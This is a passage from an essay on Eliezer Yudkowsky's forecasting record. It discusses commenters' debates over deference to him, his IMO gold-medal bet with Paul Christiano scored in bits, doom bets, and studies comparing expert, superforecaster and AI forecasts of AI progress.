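Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the post for mistakes before it went up, and other people argued his side in the comments. Habryka compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his pre-2002 views. He also noted that the 2001 passage describes its dates as "only a guess". Rob Bensinger was less forgiving, calling the nanotechnology date a "totally fair data point" about overly aggressive forecasts. He also thought the institute had been very dumb to expect its first untested idea to produce AGI.

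Bensinger also conceded that Yudkowsky's later work had put too much probability on clean, understandable routes to AGI and too little on messy, brute-force ones. As a result, he thought, Yudkowsky had underestimated the computing power AGI would need and overestimated the importance of AI rewriting itself. Bensinger still thought Hanson had done worse. So did Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003. Gwern thought simple, general architectures, a few dozen lines of code long, were taking over one field after another, much as Yudkowsky had expected.

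One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's early dates counted in his favour. The commenter supposed that Yudkowsky's 1999 guess of 2020 for a runaway AI left about 15% of his probability for 2025 to 2030, while sensible sceptics would have given those years 1%. If AGI arrives in that period, he would beat the sceptics by 3.9 bits on the log score, a large margin for one question. But the commenter invented the 15%, and a forecaster who thought 2020 the most likely year could have put 3% or 30% on those years.

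Another commenter argued that nobody should hold a failed extinction forecast against its author, because if it had come true, no one would be left to notice. Someone replied with the example of being tied up beside a friend who insists that a device across the room has a 50% chance of exploding every minute. If the friend is right, the chance of surviving ten minutes is about one in a thousand, so anyone who does survive has good reason to doubt him. The commenter conceded the point but was still uneasy about marking someone down for a belief he could never have profited from betting on. The reply is correct, and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast counts against him.

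In a comment after the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen his examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He planned to say so and picked the examples that came to mind, but then realised they were probably a biased sample. Rather than take the time for a thorough review, he dropped the claim that they were representative and added caveats. He now thought that he should have described this process in the post, that his conclusion about deference needed more support, and that he might remove the coherence example.

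He stood by the charge of overconfidence. He argued that founding an organisation and spending years on a predicted catastrophe is very different from writing a bad school essay, and that the old prediction closely resembled the new one about AI. Habryka answered that the only two clear examples came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they couldn't support a claim about every stage.

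Habryka is right about that. The clear cases show that Yudkowsky could be dramatically wrong at 20, when he was already devoting his life to the subject. We can't tell from them how often he was wrong later, because Garfinkel didn't count how many predictions he made.

### The charge of a double standard

Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's review on Twitter, and Bensinger objected. Jotto999 had refused to count Yudkowsky's unscored successes as a track record, but when Garfinkel used the same kind of predictions to give Yudkowsky a bad track record, Bensinger complained, "you slam the retweet button". Bensinger already disliked defining "track record" so narrowly, because that would exclude both Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. But he wanted people who used the definition to apply it consistently.

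Jotto999 called this a strawman, arguing that by Bensinger's logic nobody could question the performance of a pundit who lacks formal scores, as nearly all pundits do. Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's post was not a real forecasting record either. But if someone without a record suggests that they have been good at anticipating events, Jotto999 thought it reasonable to point out things they said that seem wrong. Jotto999 wrote that evidence comes in degrees, and that bets are less informative than Metaculus forecasts but better than nothing.

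This is a fair answer to half of the charge. A few bad misses can rebut the suggestion that someone is reliably right, but a few hits can't establish it. However, if unscored misses are evidence, so are unscored hits, and Yudkowsky had some real hits. A consistent critic would give both a little weight and treat neither as a track record.

### Ideas or probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, downvoted Garfinkel's review even though he agreed that people relied on Yudkowsky too much. He thought the method rewarded people who never say anything bold. He argued that developing original ideas is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that anyone who does it will have a mixed track record. In his view, people should defer to original thinkers mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and then discount their exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky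 could be unusually innovative without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. He said most people in the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the danger was nearer 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said that Ngo's view suited people whose job is to have new ideas, but that funders need the probabilities to decide whether to move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. Ngo doubted this, saying that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, the error would be negligible compared with the other uncertainties in making grants.

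Shah's biosecurity example shows why a twofold error in the estimated risk from AI can have a much larger effect. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone only helps if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so the value of prevention has to be multiplied by the chance of surviving AI. At a 50% risk from AI, that chance is one in two. At 99.99%, the figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, it is one in 10,000, and biosecurity is worth 5,000 times less. Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%, which would still make biosecurity worth ten times less than at 50%. In Ngo's own illustration of a twofold error, 90% where the right figure is 45%, correcting the error raises the chance of survival from 10% to 55%.

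Ngo then proposed deferring to experts' whole worldviews rather than to their answers on individual questions. Each worldview would get a share of one's resources, to be used for whatever is most important according to that worldview. Biosecurity would still get funding despite Yudkowsky's pessimism, because only the share assigned to his worldview would go elsewhere. Ngo also pointed out that accurate predictions don't guarantee good advice. Someone might foresee that computing power drives AI progress without knowing what anyone should do about it.

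Shah accepted that this was a reasonable model, but somebody still has to set the shares, and cutting one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources. He thought people could use experts' past beliefs to set them. In a rough rating out of ten, he gave past beliefs five for how easy they are to evaluate and three for how well they indicate an expert's future impact. He gave the results of an expert's past recommendations one for ease and seven as an indicator.

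Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky's arguments, which Garfinkel also recommended. But Shah is right about anyone who has to act on a numerical forecast. In 2022 Yudkowsky was mocking the dates other people predicted and saying doom was nearly certain, and for claims like those his calibration matters much more than his originality.

### Grading old statements by machine

Garfinkel had skipped the thorough accounting because it would take too long. By 2026 AI could do much of that work. In *The Prediction Archive*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) describes a public database of the same name that uses AI to track predictions over many decades and check them against events. It contains tens of thousands of predictions, including those of Scott Alexander and Warren Buffett. Tabarrok was surprised to find himself the highest-ranked individual. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan had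 been more accurate but had made fewer predictions, while Tyler Cowen had made many more and was only somewhat less accurate.

The ranking uses the Wilson score, a statistical method that allows for small samples. Rankings of this kind usually order people by the low end of the plausible range for their true success rate. For someone with nine correct predictions out of ten, the low end of the usual 95% range is about 60%. For someone with 80 out of 100, it is about 71%, so the second person ranks higher.

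This largely answers Jotto999's complaint about cherry-picking, since neither an admirer nor a critic chooses which statements to count. It also reduces the labour, which had been so great that hardly anyone had attempted this for a public figure's old writing. Some selection remains, because someone still decides whose work to include and the AI classifies which sentences are predictions. Tabarrok noticed that some of the statements it had marked seemed to be about current events, and advised treating the numbers with caution.

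An AI grader can't recover probabilities that people never gave. A tally of right and wrong answers counts a hesitant guess the same as a certain one, so it can't test for overconfidence, which was Garfinkel's main charge against Yudkowsky. It also rewards people for predicting things that everybody expects. Vague wording is just as hard for an AI to judge as for a human. Christiano and Habryka had both thought hard about the FOOM debate and still couldn't agree on what the basement scenario implied. An AI grader would have to pick one of their readings, and its choice could decide whether Yudkowsky was marked right.

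## Bets and scored forecasts

Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano is easier to judge than the FOOM debate, because both men gave a probability in advance. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence that he is the better forecaster, because his probability was just twice Christiano's.

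### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano arrived at the question during their exchange in late 2021. Yudkowsky first gave "at least 16%" for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI. He then saw that its rules required the developers to release the system before the contest, so a capable AI could fail on a technicality, and he restated his forecast to be about technical capability. Christiano reached his own figure after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the terms and invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit for a win. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

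Christiano did not think the question was close to his real disagreement with Yudkowsky, which was about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a sudden success there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The two were also optimistic about similar methods.

They had looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until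 the world was too close to ending for four more years of growth. Christiano didn't expect a $10 trillion model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced an AI that had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that a public prediction market on the question had resolved yes, "with Paul confirming".

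### What the win was worth

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so on the log score he gained

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

Without a gold medal he would have lost only a little:

log₂(0.84 / 0.92) = −0.13 bits.

Someone who had trusted the two men equally, and judged them by this bet alone, would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, they would give Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. Christiano included these weights in his post, but a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and said 1.05 would be more reasonable than 2. Christiano moved the weights to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

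Such bets also build a record slowly. If 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. A 20-to-1 lead over Christiano is 4.3 bits, so he would need about 87 independent bets like this one to expect a lead that size. Larger disagreements are far more informative. If he had said 50% each time and that had been the correct probability, five bets would have been enough to expect the same lead.

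Other people gave higher probabilities than Yudkowsky. When Christiano's post went up, one commenter gave 30%, and another had just placed a bet that moved a play-money market on the question from 58% down to 40%. Someone who stayed at 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits. A commenter also thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. The result therefore favors Yudkowsky over Christiano, but it is hardly evidence that Yudkowsky saw something the field had missed.

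Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He was more confident in this forecast than in the one about gold because he thought an AI might well get an easy set of problems in one of the four contests and win gold without being able to solve the hardest ones. Neither of the 2025 systems solved the sixth problem. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this, so the result could not improve Christiano's score relative to his. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits from the AIs' failure.

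The 2025 Olympiad was unusually lopsided, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, the American team's coach, gave the five problems that the AIs solved difficulty ratings of 25 or less, and the sixth a 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google's AI had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals revealed little about new capabilities, though it was impressed that the systems produced five proofs without a logical gap when allowed only one submission.

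Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because Epoch AI was asking what the contest revealed to someone who already knew what AI could do in mid-2025, whereas the bet was about whether AI would get that far. Christiano's 8% already allowed for a lucky year. He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. By his own account, the result should have moved him towards Yudkowsky on these larger questions as well.

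### Two losses and the end of the world

A commenter on Jotto999's post, niplav, found two other bets by Yudkowsky in a public registry, both of which he had lost. Another commenter, philh, added that one was at even odds and that in the other Yudkowsky had staked 1 against Gwern Branwen's 20. That bet was worth making if Yudkowsky thought he had more than a 5% chance of winning, so he may well have expected to lose it. PeterMcCluskey cited a success, recalling that Yudkowsky had tried to time the stock market and bought on 23 March 2020, the day it hit its low for the year. PeterMcCluskey knew of no other attempt. Jotto999 replied that this added little to a track record, which is also true of the two lost bets.

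The bet with Bryan Caplan is about the subject Yudkowsky cares about most. DirectedEvolution, who had corresponded with Caplan, described it as an even bet of $100, adjusted for inflation, on whether the world would be destroyed by 1 January 2030. DirectedEvolution had concluded that nobody can work out a person's confidence from the odds on an apocalypse, so by that reasoning the even odds don't show that Yudkowsky thought this about 50% likely.

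Someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect afterwards, so the other side has to pay first and get the money back, with winnings, if the world survives. This makes the bet a loan. A person who receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years is borrowing at about 7% a year, which someone short of cash might accept without believing in doom. Someone who is certain of doom might refuse because they have nothing they want to buy. Jotto999 praised the Caplan bet in the post but agreed in the comments that it gives "very little information".

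Scoring an extinction forecast without money is open to MondSemmel's objection that nobody would be left to do the scoring. Suppose the real risk is 10% a year, one forecaster says 10%, and another says zero. Each year that people survive, the second forecaster gains another 0.15 bits on the first, despite being wrong. In the year of the extinction, the second forecaster's log score becomes infinitely bad, but nobody is left to record it. Testing Yudkowsky's judgment by scoring therefore requires questions about events before extinction.

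### Do experts forecast AI better?

Researchers have since at least partly tested two of Jotto999's claims about such questions: that experts have only a small edge, "however special you think AI is", and that short-range calibration is the best guide to long-range skill.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began one of the earlier tests in 2021. He commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) each June from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% in 2022 on MATH, a collection of contest problems, but AI reached 50.3%. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year. The 2023 result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community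 did slightly better than he did. He ranked AI experts from a separate tournament third, that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with top results in earlier forecasting contests) fourth, and Hypermind last.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that experts underestimated AI even more than forecasters did, but he based this on hallway conversations. He guessed that experts did better in 2023 partly because they had made formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy. This supports Jotto999's advice to write forecasts down, though not the claim about expertise. The evidence is weak because it covers only two benchmarks, and some experts did badly. Alex Wei, who announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, had been Steinhardt's doctoral student. In 2021 Wei predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

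In the separate tournament, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the experts' lead on the log score.

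| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the superforecasters were much further off. Christiano lost the bet, but his forecast of 8% scored about as well as the experts' and 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky's scored 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters', even though they made theirs some months later. This is probably his best result on a scored forecast against the kind of forecaster Jotto999 recommended, but it covers only one question.

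The experts' combined lead of 6 bits is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four questions depended on how fast AI improved, and anyone who underestimated that was likely to miss on all of them. If the questions were independent, the lead would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. In the extreme case, the four questions amount to one test with an average lead of 1.5 bits, which favours the experts by less than 3 to 1. The same problem affects any record made up mostly of AI questions, since someone who generally expects rapid progress can look like a very good forecaster for several years without knowing much about any particular question.

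Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts were further off on two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more from the technologies they study, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Jotto999 was right about experts in general, but the experts in this tournament had an advantage on AI.

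More recent forecasts show much the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

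His comparison is less formal than the tournament, since he chose what to include and was also judging his own forecasts. It includes an expert forecast that was far too slow. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. But most of the slower forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

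### From short questions to long ones

Jotto999's argument about long-range forecasting is harder to test because the long-range questions haven't resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute could only check whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions held different views about the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

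In this tournament, forecasters with better scores didn't give lower estimates of the risk of extinction. That is a problem for Jotto999's claim that Yudkowsky overstated the odds about a thousandfold, which relied on what forecasters with good scores tend to say. It is less of a problem for the argument that calibrated people are more likely to be right about the distant future. That may still be true, but if accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views, we can't use their scores to choose among those views.

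The next group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, which will test forecasts over eight years instead of two or three. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Letting a named person decide is one way to avoid having to define AGI, but the answer then depends partly on Bostrom himself.

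Nobody can yet be calibrated on the arrival of AGI, since it is a single event that hasn't happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The researchers warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but not on a vague question decades away. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight the forecasts of AI researchers, who know the subject, against those of superforecasters, who know how to forecast. The tournament offers some basis for benchmark questions, but Sarma and colleagues are right that this may not carry over to AGI.

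Skill may not carry over from one short-range subject to another either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that reason by writing notes to themselves, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a big surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as he had feared. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, has been roughly on track about the technology, but it had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete with one another.

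Nardo argues that politics and culture will increasingly decide how AI goes, and that nobody can forecast them by extending a graph. The comparison uses a few selected examples rather than a score, but it is fair because the same person made both kinds of prediction in the same essay. If the pattern is general, it limits what Yudkowsky could prove even with excellent benchmark forecasts, because whether AI kills everyone also depends on how governments and companies respond.

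In 2022 Jotto999 had to compare Yudkowsky with human crowds, but AI can now provide the comparison. Metaculus regularly sets a team of its professional forecasters against the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on another benchmark.

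These results are for ordinary questions, such as those about elections and economies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI progress is an exception, because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one within months. If that question resolves to yes, a forecaster who had publicly said 50% would gain 3.3 bits on those forecasters, more than three times what Yudkowsky gained on Christiano.
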